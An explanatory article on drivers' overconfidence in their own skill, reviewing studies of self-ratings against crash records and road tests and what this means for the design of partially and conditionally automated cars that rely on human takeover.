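# Overconfidence in driving skill and the design of cars that rely on human supervision or takeover

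## What automated driving asks of the driver

Drivers are overconfident in their skill when they believe they drive better than an objective measure shows, or rank higher among other drivers than they do. This is common. In surveys, most drivers place themselves above the middle, and many people with a history of crashes and traffic offences still call their driving good. For a long time this mattered mainly to driving instructors, insurers and road-safety campaigners. It now matters to engineers too, because most automated cars available to private buyers require a person to supervise them or be ready to take over while they steer and brake by themselves.

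The person who must supervise the car or take over from it is whoever happens to own, rent or borrow it. People who design or approve such systems need to know how much they can safely ask of actual drivers, including those who drive badly and think they drive well.

### Partial and conditional automation

The usual terms come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), in which the engineers' standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). Features that step in only for a moment, such as automatic emergency braking, are excluded. Levels 2 and 3 depend most on the driver's judgement, and *Driving Automation Definitions* gives a plain test for telling them apart: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls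 speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible throughout. In conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives itself within set limits and the driver may look away, but must take over when asked.

Partial automation gives the driver the job of watching without acting. Safe Autonomy (2021), a blog on the safety of automated vehicles, points out that the automation may or may not see a given object, and may or may not respond properly to it. The driver can't count on an alarm either. *Levels of automation*, from the carmakers' trade body Alliance for Automotive Innovation, describes the driver as always ready to take control "with or without warning". So the driver has to notice both the hazard and the car's failure to deal with it. The second task, which ordinary driving doesn't involve, is awkward because a car that has braked for the last five hundred slow lorries will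 probably brake for this one, and waiting to find out leaves the driver less time to brake.

Staying focused on the road without taking an active part in driving can also wear a person out, according to *What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?*, a fact sheet from SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, warns in *partial automation safeguards* that partial automation makes it easier for attention to wander, which is the reason for fitting a driver monitoring system.

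Under conditional automation, the driver no longer has to supervise the car but must resume control on request. The standard calls this person a "fallback-ready user", someone who may answer messages or watch a film but must be fit to drive again at short notice. Most of the time this is easier than supervising, but it gives the driver less practice at driving. SWOV raises the loss of driving skill as a particular concern at Level 3, where the car does much of the everyday driving and returns control in situations it cannot manage. Drivers may then judge their skill by driving they did years earlier.

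SAE International defines each of these roles by what the design expects of the driver, not by how people behave. In its example, somebody who uses adaptive cruise control and fails to monitor the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. A Level 2 label therefore specifies who should be watching the road, but not whether anybody is. Safe Autonomy concludes from this that a car designed to do only the minimum needed to fit the Level 2 or Level 3 definition is unlikely to be safe.

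### One takeover, step by step

Suppose a car with conditional automation is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway while its driver watches a film. A broken-down lorry blocks the lane ahead, and the automation cannot handle it, so the car issues a takeover request seven seconds before it would reach the lorry. This interval is called the time budget. Seven seconds is a common choice in experiments, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles. At 120 km/h, the car covers about 230 metres in that time.

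The driver must first notice the signal, which may be a sound, a light, a vibration or a combination of these. The driver must then look up, put the tablet down and get hands and feet back to the controls. These movements are close to reflex, and Liang and colleagues cite studies in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready hardly changed from one takeover situation to another.

Understanding the scene is harder. The driver has not seen the road for several minutes and has to work out almost at once that the lorry is stationary, how fast the car is closing on it, and whether the vehicle in the next lane will leave a gap. The driver needs to know all this before choosing sensibly between braking, changing lane and doing both.

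Takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate action on the steering wheel or pedals. Researchers usually count an action as deliberate if it turns the wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Some studies end the measurement earlier, when the driver's hands touch the wheel. This measures physical readiness, but the driver may not yet have understood anything about the lorry. Published takeover times can therefore differ because the researchers timed different events.

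After taking over, the driver still has to complete the manoeuvre and stabilise the car by straightening up after the swerve, settling in the new lane and matching the speed of the traffic. Takeover times average about three seconds across studies, although some drivers need far longer. A driver who takes three seconds has four seconds and about 130 metres left for all of this, and drivers who feel short of time tend to overreact.

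In real takeovers, the steps overlap rather than following this order strictly. A startled driver can brake hard before understanding the situation, which gives a short takeover time but may cause a rear-end collision. Under partial automation, the sequence also starts differently. The driver should already be watching the road and understand the scene, but the car may not request a takeover, in which case the driver has to act on their own suspicion that something is wrong.

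Ordinary driving gives people daily practice at braking, steering and reading traffic they have been following, but almost none at taking back control after watching a film instead of the road. Years of driving are therefore a poor basis for guessing how well they would handle the whole takeover.

### Overestimation, overplacement and calibration

"Overconfident" covers several different errors, and a driver can make one without the others.

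Overestimation means believing one's performance is better than an objective measure shows. For example, if a driver expects to get 36 of 40 items right on a road test and the examiner marks 28 correct, the driver has overestimated by 8 items, or 20 percentage points.

Overplacement means believing one ranks higher among other people than one does. If 100 people take that same test and a driver who guesses 20th place comes 60th, the driver has overplaced by 40 places. A driver who predicts a score of 28 and gets 28 has not overestimated the score, but can still be badly wrong about how many other people did better.

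Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their measured performance, and judging it takes repeated trials. Suppose a driver faces 20 simulated hazards and says before each one that they are 90% sure of avoiding it. If they avoid 18, their confidence matches their performance. If they avoid 13, or 65%, their confidence is 25 percentage points too high. Good calibration doesn't require good driving, since a driver who says 60% each time and avoids 12 of the 20 is perfectly calibrated despite crashing eight times.

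The difference matters for automated cars because psychologists find overplacement more often on tasks that feel easy and overestimation more often on hard ones. A quiet commute is easy, but a takeover at motorway speed is rare and hard, so a driver's rank among commuters, even an accurate one, is a poor guide to whether that driver would avoid the lorry. Designers most need to know how well the driver would perform in absolute terms, and how far the driver's expectation differs from that.

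### Three beliefs that people confuse

Discussions of overconfidence and automated cars often treat three beliefs as one: "I drive well", "the car drives well" and "I can step in fast enough". These beliefs can lead to quite different crashes, as three invented cases show.

A man who has driven for twenty years and thinks he is very good at it uses partial automation on a wet motorway. The car drops back further from the traffic ahead than he thinks necessary, so he overrides it by pressing the accelerator to close the gap. When the traffic stops suddenly, he brakes too late. He was watching the road the whole time and did not trust the car much, so an inattention warning would not have gone off. He misjudged speed and distance and was certain that he had judged them correctly.

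The second driver considers herself nervous and mediocre. She bought a car with partial automation because she thinks it drives better than she does, and for six months it has stopped for everything. She has begun to read messages while driving. One evening a trailer stands half in her lane, the automation does not respond, and she does not brake either. This is overreliance, which means leaving a task to automation that cannot be depended on to do it. SWOV describes the remedy as calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the car can do. A course that lowered her opinion of her own driving would not calibrate her trust in the car, and might make her rely on it even more.

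In the third case, the driver has conditional automation and looks away, as the rules allow. He knows that the car has limits and considers himself an average driver. He has a laptop on his knees and is sure that a couple of seconds will be enough to take over. The takeover request comes when it should. He gets rid of the laptop and grabs the wheel in time, but steers into a lane that already has a car in it. He overestimated how quickly he could do a task he had never practised, especially how quickly he could understand the situation after looking up.

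Separating the beliefs matters when someone uses a crash as evidence. The woman's crash is not evidence of whether drivers overrate their skill, although a report that a "complacent driver" failed to react could easily be used to argue that they do. A survey question about how well people drive addresses only the first belief. The third is a form of overestimation, but only of ability at one narrow task, and researchers have to measure whether it rises and falls with self-rated skill in general.

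Drivers can also be wrong about which features are switched on. SWOV gives the example of a driver who brakes late or not at all because they wrongly believe that the system that keeps a safe distance is active. This mistake is easy to make because, as SAE International explains, the level of automation depends on which feature is in use at that moment. The same car can be at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 2, or under manual control, a minute after the jam clears.

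### Which cars use which arrangement

In late 2026, several large carmakers are focusing on partial automation. Germany's vehicle authority has approved a Mercedes-Benz Level 2 system that assists along a whole navigation route, including turns at junctions and stops at traffic lights (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*). The driver remains responsible throughout. Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich get the system from December, and a wider German launch should follow in the first half of 2027. BMW includes a hands-free motorway assistant on early 2027 versions of the iX3, X5, 7 Series and i7 (Boeriu, 2026, *BMW Highway Assistant Subscription Extended To Six Years*). Such systems are also moving into cheaper vehicles, which will bring them to a wider range of drivers. Ford is aiming to offer a hands-free system on an electric pickup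 costing $28,350 (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*).

The companies that led conditional automation in Europe are pulling back from it. The new Mercedes S-Class and the revised EQS no longer offer Drive Pilot, the company's Level 3 system. *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports that the system worked only at up to 64 km/h, in congested motorway traffic, by day, in good weather and on mapped roads. BMW has left Level 3 off the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, but is still developing it, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Stellantis has shelved its Level 3 system before selling any, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

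General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen is testing Level 3 in the Chinese city of Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). For the next year or two, then, many more drivers will probably be supervising a car than waiting for its takeover request, and the new supervised systems will have them watching for longer stretches, on city streets as well as motorways. Driverless taxis, which now run on the Las Vegas Strip and elsewhere, require passengers to do neither.

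## Do drivers with bad records rate themselves highly?

Some people who buy cars with partial automation would fail a road test. Researchers have tried to find out whether bad drivers rate their own driving as highly as other drivers rate theirs, more highly, or slightly lower but still too high.

A bad record can mean past crashes, traffic offences or the mistakes an examiner counts on a test drive. A driver can have one without the others, and self-rated skill is not related to all of them in the same way.

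### Most drivers place themselves above the middle

The best-known figures come from Svenson (1981), *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, which studied 161 students, 81 in the United States and 80 in Sweden. Some rated their skill relative to the other participants, and others rated their safety. Among those who rated their skill, 93% of the Americans and 69% of the Swedes put themselves above the median. Among those who rated their safety, 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes did.

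Only half of a group can be above its median. If everyone had the same idea of skill, at least 43% of the Americans and 19% of the Swedes who rated their skill ranked themselves too high. Many were only slightly too high, though. The median Swedish answer was in the 51–60% band, so half of that group claimed to be at most slightly above the middle.

For four decades, no one closely repeated Svenson's experiment with a large sample. In the preregistered study *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) asked 1,203 American drivers online to compare themselves with other drivers in their state. They also varied the answer scale, because their best reconstruction of Svenson's scale had no middle option, so a person who felt exactly average had to pick the band just below or just above the median. On that scale, 91% put their skill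 above the median. When the researchers added an "average" option, that figure fell to 78%, while the share who placed themselves below the middle only fell from 9% to 7%. So some of the people who rate themselves above the median feel average and round up when they have to choose.

The most recent large survey, the *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026), had a similar result. It covered a nationally representative sample of 2,699 American drivers and was done for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity. 61% of drivers considered themselves more skilful than others and 4% less skilful, while 78% considered themselves safer and 1% less safe. But half thought they drove at about the same speed as others, and 19% thought they drove faster, so people do not claim to be better than average at everything.

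Drivers can rate themselves above average without claiming to be exceptional. In *Comparative perceptions of driver ability* (1986), up to 80% of drivers rated themselves above average on several important characteristics, yet they rated themselves below "a very good driver".

Figures like Svenson's show that some people must be wrong about their rank, but not which people. The mistaken ones could be dangerous drivers who think they are excellent, or decent drivers who rank 60th out of 100 and guess 40th. To tell these apart, researchers need a self-rating and a driving record for the same person.

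### Crash records

In 1965, Preston and Harris compared 50 drivers who were in hospital after a crash with 50 who had no history of crashes, matching them by sex, age, race and education. The police held 34 of the 50 hospital patients responsible for their crashes, but the patients rated their own driving almost exactly as highly as the crash-free drivers did. Koppel and colleagues credit this work with inspiring Svenson.

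The patients rated themselves about as highly as the other drivers did, so the result does not show that bad drivers have an especially high opinion of themselves, as people sometimes claim. The two groups were also not clearly divided into bad and good drivers, because the police did not blame 16 of the patients and some of the crash-free drivers may have been lucky. A comparison of 50 people with 50 will also often miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation, so the patients could have been somewhat more or less confident than the others.

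Lesley Ross and colleagues at the University of Alabama at Birmingham later studied 350 drivers in Maryland aged 65 to 91 and found no relationship between their self-ratings and a history of crashes or other adverse driving outcomes. The news agency UPI reported in 2012 that 85% rated their driving good or excellent and 25% reported a crash. Those percentages alone show only that at least 10% of the drivers had both crashed and rated themselves that highly. If self-ratings were completely unrelated to crashes, the share would be about 21%, or 74 of the 350.

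Self-ratings in this study varied little, which limits what it can show about any link with crash records. Nobody called their driving poor, and fewer than 1% called it fair. The University of Alabama at Birmingham did report one association, between drivers' self-ratings and whether anybody had advised them to stop driving or to drive less.

Crashes are also too rare to be a good measure of one person's skill. Suppose a careless driver has a 5% chance of crashing in any year and a careful driver has half that. The careless driver has a 77% chance of going five years without a crash, compared with 88% for the careful one. Most careless drivers can therefore take five crash-free years as evidence of their skill.

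Groeger and Grande (1996), in *Self-preserving assessments of skill*, found signs that drivers do reason like this. They asked more than 300 drivers to compare their ability with a novice's. Drivers rated themselves higher the more they had driven without a crash or an endorsement (a traffic offence noted on the licence), and lower the more errors they reported making in other everyday tasks.

A driving instructor then assessed more than 100 of the same people. Their self-ratings were unrelated to their actual ability, but they were related to the instructor's comments and to what the drivers had said about themselves in the earlier study. Groeger and Grande argue that drivers form a stable but inaccurate view of themselves as they gain experience and nothing contradicts it. The Maryland result about advice to stop driving fits this explanation, since a warning from a relative or doctor contradicts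 that view, and most drivers never get one.

However, the amount of crash-free driving depends partly on how long someone has been driving. A driver with thirty crash-free years has ten times as much of it as a driver with three, though neither has crashed. Some of the link with self-ratings may therefore come from years of driving. Koppel and colleagues also found that ratings rose with age and driving experience.

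Levy and colleagues reported in 2013 that older people who thought they drove better than their peers had fewer adverse driving events afterwards. This is harder to reconcile with the popular view that bad drivers are overconfident. The drivers rated themselves before the events, so the events cannot have influenced the ratings. Some of these people may have been right about their driving.

Marottoli and Richardson (1998), in *Confidence in, and self-rating of, driving ability among older drivers*, found no association between drivers' records and either their self-ratings or their confidence in particular situations. They interviewed 125 active drivers aged 77 and over in New Haven, Connecticut, and looked at about six years of crashes, moving violations and police stops. All of the drivers rated themselves average or better for their age, and most chose better. Self-ratings and confidence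 were also not associated with on-road performance, although only 35 people took the road test.

New Haven drivers who covered more miles were more likely to rate themselves above their peers. This complicates any comparison of confidence with crashes, because people who drive more have more chances to crash even if they drive equally well. Confident drivers could have as many crashes as others but fewer per mile, and researchers would miss this difference unless they accounted for distance.

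Across these studies, drivers who have had crashes do not reliably rate themselves lower than drivers who have not, but none shows that they rate themselves higher.

### Offences and risky habits

Unlike most crashes, offences are often deliberate. A driver who feels in full control of the car may see little reason to keep to the speed limit, so self-rated skill seems more likely to be linked to offences than to crashes.

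Zhang and Steinbach compared the 61% of drivers who considered themselves more skilful than others with the rest, looking at whether they had done various risky things more than once in the past 30 days. After adjustment for age, gender, education, region, social stress and how people drove in the neighbourhood, the self-described skilful drivers had 45% higher odds of tailgating or changing lanes rapidly, 43% higher odds of driving without a seat belt and 32% higher odds of driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway. They were also more likely to use a phone hands-free.

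These are moderate differences. About 40% of all drivers had sped on a freeway more than once that month, so 32% higher odds correspond to roughly 43% of the confident drivers and 36% of the rest. The survey found no reliable difference in several other risky habits, including texting, handheld calls, driving while drowsy and speeding on residential streets. According to the survey's text, confident drivers ran red lights more often, but its regression table shows 27% lower odds. One of the two must be wrong, so that result is unreliable until the error is corrected.

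The word "skill" may cover two beliefs that have opposite relationships to traffic violations. In *Self-Assessed Driving Skills and Risky Driver Behaviour Among Young Drivers* (2022), young people rated their perceptual-motor skills, broadly their handling of the car, separately from their safety skills. Those who rated their handling highly tended to rate their safety skills lower. They also reported more ordinary and aggressive violations, but fewer errors and lapses. Young people who rated their safety skills highly reported less of all of these. A survey with only a general question about skill does not distinguish people who rate their handling highly from those who rate their caution highly.

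The smaller number of errors is hard to interpret. Drivers who handle a car well may make fewer mistakes, but they reported both their skill and their mistakes themselves, and a driver who does not notice cutting off another driver will not report it. Reports of violations are less affected by this problem because people usually know when they are speeding, although some will not admit it.

*Perceived invulnerability in traffic* (2025) suggests one way confidence could lead to offences. It cites a Romanian study in which drivers who overestimated their ability to manage traffic situations saw less risk in them and behaved more dangerously. Offending could also increase confidence, since someone who has driven too fast for ten years without hitting anything may see that as good evidence that they can handle it.

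### Driving that an expert observed

In a road test, an expert watches each person drive the same roads. The result depends much less on luck than a crash record does, and it does not rely on the driver's memory. One large study tested 270 people aged 70 to 88, recruited through the electoral roll. The assessors judged 47 of them (17%) potentially unsafe, and about 31 of those 47 (66%) had rated their own driving good to excellent.

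Some of the 270 drivers made errors so serious that the driving instructor had to take control of the car, yet they rated their driving no lower than the rest did. Drivers whose self-ratings exceeded their test results by the widest margin were also significantly more likely to report a crash in the previous five years. This doesn't show that drivers who rate themselves highly crash more, because a driver with an ordinary self-rating can also have a wide margin if they drive very badly on the test.

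Freund, Colgrove and colleagues (2005), in *Self-rated driving performance among elderly drivers referred for driving evaluation*, found that confident drivers were more often unsafe. The participants were 65 or older and had all been referred for a driving evaluation, so most had probably given somebody reason to doubt their driving. The researchers asked them how well they expected to drive that day compared with others their age, and had them drive a simulator for 30 minutes. The risk of unsafe driving was 4.13 times as high among those who expected to do at least a little better than their peers as among those who did not.

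That number comes from a small sample, since only 47 of the 152 people who enrolled both answered the question and completed the drive. The published percentages correspond to 16 unsafe drivers among the 31 who expected to do better, and 2 among the 16 who did not. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.08 to 15.78, so the true difference could be very small or very large. If one more driver in the second group had driven unsafely, the ratio would have been 2.75, with an interval from 0.94 to 8.07, and would no longer have been statistically significant.

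Freund and colleagues also gave the participants a short test of mental functioning. Scores did not differ between people with high and low expectations, so general mental decline does not obviously explain who expected too much.

Younger drivers overrate themselves on the road too. In *How accurately do drivers evaluate their own driving behavior*, Amado, Arikan and colleagues (2014) sent 158 men aged 19 to 63 on a 45-kilometre drive lasting about 80 minutes. An expert observer in the car recorded errors and violations. Afterwards, the observer and the driver each filled in a questionnaire about how the driver had done.

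The drivers generally rated themselves higher than the expert rated them. The gap was larger among men who had made more errors and violations, and among those the expert judged unsafe. The two sets of ratings still had low to moderate correlations, mainly for errors, speeding and running traffic lights. Men who drove worse in these respects tended to rate themselves slightly lower, but not as low as the expert did.

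Inexperience may contribute to overconfidence, since new drivers have had little chance to find out how good they are. According to *Primus inter pares effect in high schools*, a paper on people's tendency to think themselves better than average, candidates who failed the driving test in Finland and the Netherlands had largely overestimated their skills. But *Perceived invulnerability in traffic* cites work by Navarro and colleagues in which both novices and experienced drivers had misplaced confidence. SWOV's study *Do young novice drivers overestimate their driving skills more than experienced drivers* is subtitled "Different methods lead to different conclusions".

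de Craen, Twisk and colleagues (2007), in *Overestimation of Skills Affects Drivers’ Adaptation to Task Demands*, tested 83 novices and 47 experienced drivers on the road. They called a driver overconfident if he or she reported high confidence but failed the assessment, and insecure if he or she reported low confidence but passed. Everyone whose confidence matched the result counted as well calibrated. The overconfident drivers reported significantly more violations than the other groups and adapted less often to complicated traffic. They did not differ in strategic choices, the decisions that people make before they set off.

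The overconfident drivers may have broken rules and adapted badly just because they were worse drivers, not because they were overconfident. All of them had failed the test, whereas every insecure driver had passed, and the well-calibrated group mixed confident drivers who passed with unconfident drivers who failed. The fairest comparison would be between confident and unconfident drivers who had all failed.

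A stronger study design is to test people first and then follow them over time. Schlueter, Austerschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of on-road driving performance is associated with reduced driving safety*, did this with 59 healthy older drivers in Germany. A quarter of them overestimated their performance on the road, and nobody underestimated it. The overestimators did worse on both the driving test and mental tasks that matter for driving. They also had more near misses and minor at-fault crashes afterwards, which greater exposure to traffic cannot explain, because they drove fewer kilometres a year than the others.

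A quarter of 59 is only about 15 people, however, and the crashes were minor. As with de Craen's groups, the overestimators were also the poorer drivers, so poor driving alone could explain the crashes. Drivers in this study whom experts rated higher also tended to rate themselves higher.

The same research group has since repeated the exercise with people who had recently had a stroke. *Stroke survivors show an overestimation of their on-road driving performance* (Schlueter, Horstmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 stroke survivors with 17 healthy older drivers on an 18-kilometre route that included known crash blackspots. Each driver and an expert then rated the drive from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("unsatisfactory"). The expert did not know which drivers had had a stroke.

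Two months after the stroke, the survivors gave themselves an average mark of 2.3 and the healthy drivers gave themselves 2.6, a difference that could easily be chance. The expert rated the survivors worse, giving them an average of 3.1 compared with 2.1 for the healthy drivers. So the survivors drove worse but had much the same opinion of their driving. Five of the 12 survivors overestimated their performance by more than half a mark, compared with 2 of the 17 healthy drivers. Four months later, 4 of the 12 still did. Within the stroke group, though, people who drove worse tended to give themselves worse marks, so they still had some sense of how well they were driving.

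In the 2025 study, 8 of the 17 healthy drivers underestimated themselves, whereas none of the 59 healthy drivers did in 2023. Both groups were older people without serious illness, tested by the same laboratory. The samples are too small to reliably estimate the share of older drivers who overestimate their skill. The stroke group had shrunk from 30 recruits to 12, partly because some were afraid of the road test, and those who stayed may have been more confident.

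Dementia can widen the gap between how well people think they drive and how well they actually drive. *Driving with a neurodegenerative disorder* (2017), a research review, cites studies in which people with Alzheimer's disease rated their driving significantly higher than an independent evaluator did. Findings for Parkinson's disease are mixed, and in one study patients rated themselves lower than healthy drivers rated themselves.

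Other people's opinions can be just as wrong. Spouses of people with Alzheimer's disease tended to overestimate the patients' driving. In one comparison, a neurologist gave patients an average rating of 8.0, while a driving instructor gave them 5.1 and a psychologist 5.7. Pride or self-protection cannot explain why a neurologist would rate patients too highly. It is difficult to judge someone's driving without riding with them, and most drivers have never seen themselves drive.

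### As highly as others, more highly, or too highly

"Bad drivers think they are good" can mean that they rate themselves as highly as other drivers rate themselves, more highly, or merely more highly than they should. Suppose safe drivers average 8 out of 10 on a road test and rate themselves 8, while unsafe drivers average 4. The unsafe drivers might rate themselves 8, the same as the safe drivers, or 9, which is higher. They might instead rate themselves 6, which would mean they know they are worse than the safe drivers but still overestimate their driving by 2 points. They overestimate themselves in all three cases, but a high self-rating is a warning sign only if they rate themselves 9.

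The best-supported claim is that drivers with bad records rate themselves too highly. In several countries, unsafe drivers rated their own driving higher than an expert did, usually by a wider margin than safe drivers did. Some of that extra margin may come from how researchers calculate it, or from drivers and examiners defining good driving differently. But a person who calls their driving excellent shortly before an instructor has to grab the wheel is wrong by almost any definition.

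There is also fair evidence that bad drivers often rate themselves about as highly as other drivers do. The hospital patients of 1965 did, and so did the older drivers in Maryland and the German stroke survivors. But these are all findings of no clear difference, and a small study can easily miss a real one. The men whom Amado and colleagues observed and the older drivers tested in 2023 rated themselves partly in line with their performance, which suggests that bad drivers as a group may rate themselves slightly lower.

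The general claim that drivers with bad records rate themselves more highly than other drivers do is weak. For test performance, it relies mainly on Freund and colleagues' study of 47 people, and findings on crashes and offences from Groeger and Grande and from Levy and colleagues suggest the opposite. The claim has better support for some deliberate risks. Drivers who think they are more skilful than others report more tailgating and more speeding on freeways, so a carmaker should expect some of its most confident customers to drive that way.

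If unsafe drivers rated themselves more highly than other drivers do, the designer of a supervised car could use a questionnaire to pick out the most confident buyers for extra checks. If unsafe drivers rate themselves about the same as others, the questionnaire can't identify them. If they rate themselves slightly lower but still too highly, a low rating might be worth following up, but a high rating wouldn't show that a driver is safe.

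All three claims count against the common practice of making drivers responsible for judging their own ability. For example, an owner's manual might advise people to use the automation in heavy traffic only if they are confident that they can step in. Of the 47 older drivers whom the assessors judged potentially unsafe, about 31 would probably have felt confident enough to use it.

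## Checking whether the gap is real or produced by measurement

Unsafe drivers tend to rate themselves higher than an examiner does, and often about as highly as safer drivers rate themselves. Some of this gap would appear even if bad drivers knew exactly how bad they were, because crashes depend partly on luck and the usual way of sorting people by test score makes the lowest scorers look the most overconfident. A driver and an examiner may also mean different things by "good driving."

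### Most drivers who crash are ordinary drivers

In an invented population of 1,000 drivers, 900 low-risk drivers average 0.08 crashes a year and 100 high-risk drivers average 0.24. If crashes happen at random at those rates, the chance of at least one crash in five years is 1 − e^(−5 × rate), which is 33% for a low-risk driver and 70% for a high-risk one. So about 297 low-risk drivers and 70 high-risk drivers will crash in that time. The high-risk drivers make up only 19% of those who crash.

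A crash is still some evidence that a driver is high-risk, because only 5% of drivers without one are. But four out of five people who crashed are ordinary drivers who had bad luck. Even among those with two or more crashes, only 38% are high-risk.

Suppose the high-risk drivers know that they are worse and rate themselves 6 out of 10, while the others rate themselves 8. The crash group will average 7.6 and the crash-free group 7.9. If individual ratings typically vary by about 1.5 points, a study comparing 50 drivers with 50, like Preston and Harris's 1965 hospital study, would detect that difference about one time in six. Detecting it reliably would take more than 400 drivers in each group. Similar self-ratings in the two groups are therefore weak evidence that dangerous drivers lack insight. The same problem applies to the hospital study in a milder form, because the police blamed most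 of the patients for their crashes, so the group probably included more bad drivers than this example does.

De Winter, Dodou and Stanton (2015), in *A quarter of a century of the DBQ*, worked out how strong the link between crashes and any predictor could possibly be. They simulated five million drivers who differed in their underlying risk of crashing, and then correlated that risk with the crashes each driver actually had. A correlation of 1 would mean that crashes revealed the risk perfectly. The highest correlation possible follows the formula

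r_max = √(m / (m + k))

where m is the average number of crashes per driver over the period and k depends on how risk is spread across drivers. In the simulation k is 1, because a few drivers have a much higher risk than the rest. With 0.5 crashes per driver, which is typical when people report their own crashes over three years, the ceiling is 0.58. Official records contain fewer crashes, about 0.16 per driver over three years, and the ceiling drops to 0.37. In the invented population above it is 0.33, even for a researcher who knows exactly which 100 drivers are dangerous.

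A self-rating is a much worse guide to risk than that. If its true correlation with crash risk were 0.2, its expected correlation with official three-year records would be 0.2 × 0.37, or about 0.07. In a sample of 350 people, as in the Maryland study, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.10 in either direction. The study was therefore quite likely to find no relationship even if a weak one existed.

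Observed correlations are about as small as this suggests. De Winter and colleagues combined dozens of samples from the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, which asks people how often they make errors and commit violations while driving. Self-reported crashes correlated 0.13 with violations and 0.09 with errors. The link is stronger when there are more crashes to count. Among 975 new drivers who answered four surveys over three years, the correlation between violations and crashes averaged 0.14 in single surveys and rose to 0.24 when the researchers combined all four.

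Even this small link may come partly from how people answer, since someone who readily admits to speeding may also readily admit to a crash. In the few samples with officially recorded crashes, the average correlation with crashes was 0.04 for violations and −0.03 for errors. The researcher Anders af Wåhlberg and colleagues have argued that the true association is too small to matter. But people's answers about violations correlated 0.24 with their measured driving speed, so the questionnaire does pick up real behaviour.

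Luck in crash records cannot explain why most drivers rate themselves so highly. It also doesn't affect the road test results, because an examiner saw the mistakes directly.

### How sorting by score creates a gap

Road tests have a different problem. Suppose drivers rank themselves on a scale from 0 to 100, where 65 means "better than 65% of drivers". Their average answer is 65, and each extra point of true rank raises the answer by only 0.2 points. A driver's self-placement is then 65 + 0.2 × (true rank − 50). Averaging over each quarter of the drivers gives these figures:

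| Quarter of drivers by true rank | Average true rank | Average self-placement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 57.5 | +45 |
| Second | 37.5 | 62.5 | +25 |
| Third | 62.5 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Highest | 87.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

The lowest quarter looks very overconfident and the highest quarter looks modest, although everybody followed the same rule. The lowest quarter overplace themselves by 45 points. Of these, 15 come from the general upward shift, because the average answer is 65 rather than 50. The other 30 come from the weak slope, which is an example of regression to the mean. When two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be closer to average on the other.

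Many driving studies measure the gap by subtracting a test result from a self-rating. A bad result automatically widens the gap, so it isn't surprising that Amado and colleagues found wider gaps among men who drove worse. To show that bad drivers have less insight than good ones, researchers would have to show that bad drivers' self-ratings follow their performance less closely.

Chance on the day of the test adds to the effect. De Winter and colleagues point out that driving instructors' ratings have low test-retest reliability, so the same person can get quite different marks on two occasions. Someone who normally gets 30 of 40 items right will look overconfident if they predict 30 and score 25 on a bad day. The lowest scorers on any one test include many people having a bad day. Researchers can remove this part of the gap by using one drive to identify the poor drivers and a separate drive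 to measure how far off their self-ratings are.

The ends of the scale matter as well, because a driver at the bottom can err only by guessing too high. Magnus and Peresetsky (2021), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, studied this with 665 economics students in Moscow, who predicted their statistics grade halfway through the exam and earned a bonus point if they came within three points. The students were not overconfident overall, since they predicted 38.6 on average and scored 39.8. Weak students still tended to guess too high and strong students too low. Magnus and Peresetsky reproduced this pattern with a model in which each prediction is the true grade plus random error, limited by the ends of the scale.

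They conclude that the pattern is purely statistical, which goes too far. To match the curve in their data closely, they had to assume random errors with a standard deviation of about 30 points, but the actual differences between predictions and grades had a standard deviation of only 13. The limits of the scale probably explain some of the pattern, mostly near the top and bottom.

The self-ratings are still inaccurate. In the invented example, a driver in the lowest quarter believes he is better than most. The arithmetic only removes the reason for thinking he is worse at judging himself than other drivers are.

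### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

Psychologists have argued about the same arithmetic for more than twenty years. In *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported four studies using tests of humour, grammar and logic. People in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. They argued that doing a task well and recognising when it has gone badly take much the same skills, so people who lack those skills also cannot see that they lack them. This became known as the Dunning–Kruger effect.

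Applied to driving, the idea is that a driver who doesn't notice he nearly hit a cyclist won't remember a near miss, so he has no reason to think he drives badly.

The famous numbers don't establish a special lack of insight among the lowest scorers. Scientific American reports that the highest scorers placed themselves at only 68, six points above where the lowest scorers placed themselves. A single straight line, with an average of 65 and a slope of 0.08, gives both figures. Some line fits any two points, though, so this doesn't rule one out either.

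Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for such a lack of insight in a different way. If less able people judge themselves less accurately, their guesses should be more scattered than other people's, and the line relating guesses to ability should bend. Gignac and Zajenkowski gave 929 people an intelligence test and asked them to rate their own intelligence. The scatter was about the same at all levels of intelligence, and the line was essentially straight. They concluded that the effect may exist for some skills but be much smaller than earlier work suggested.

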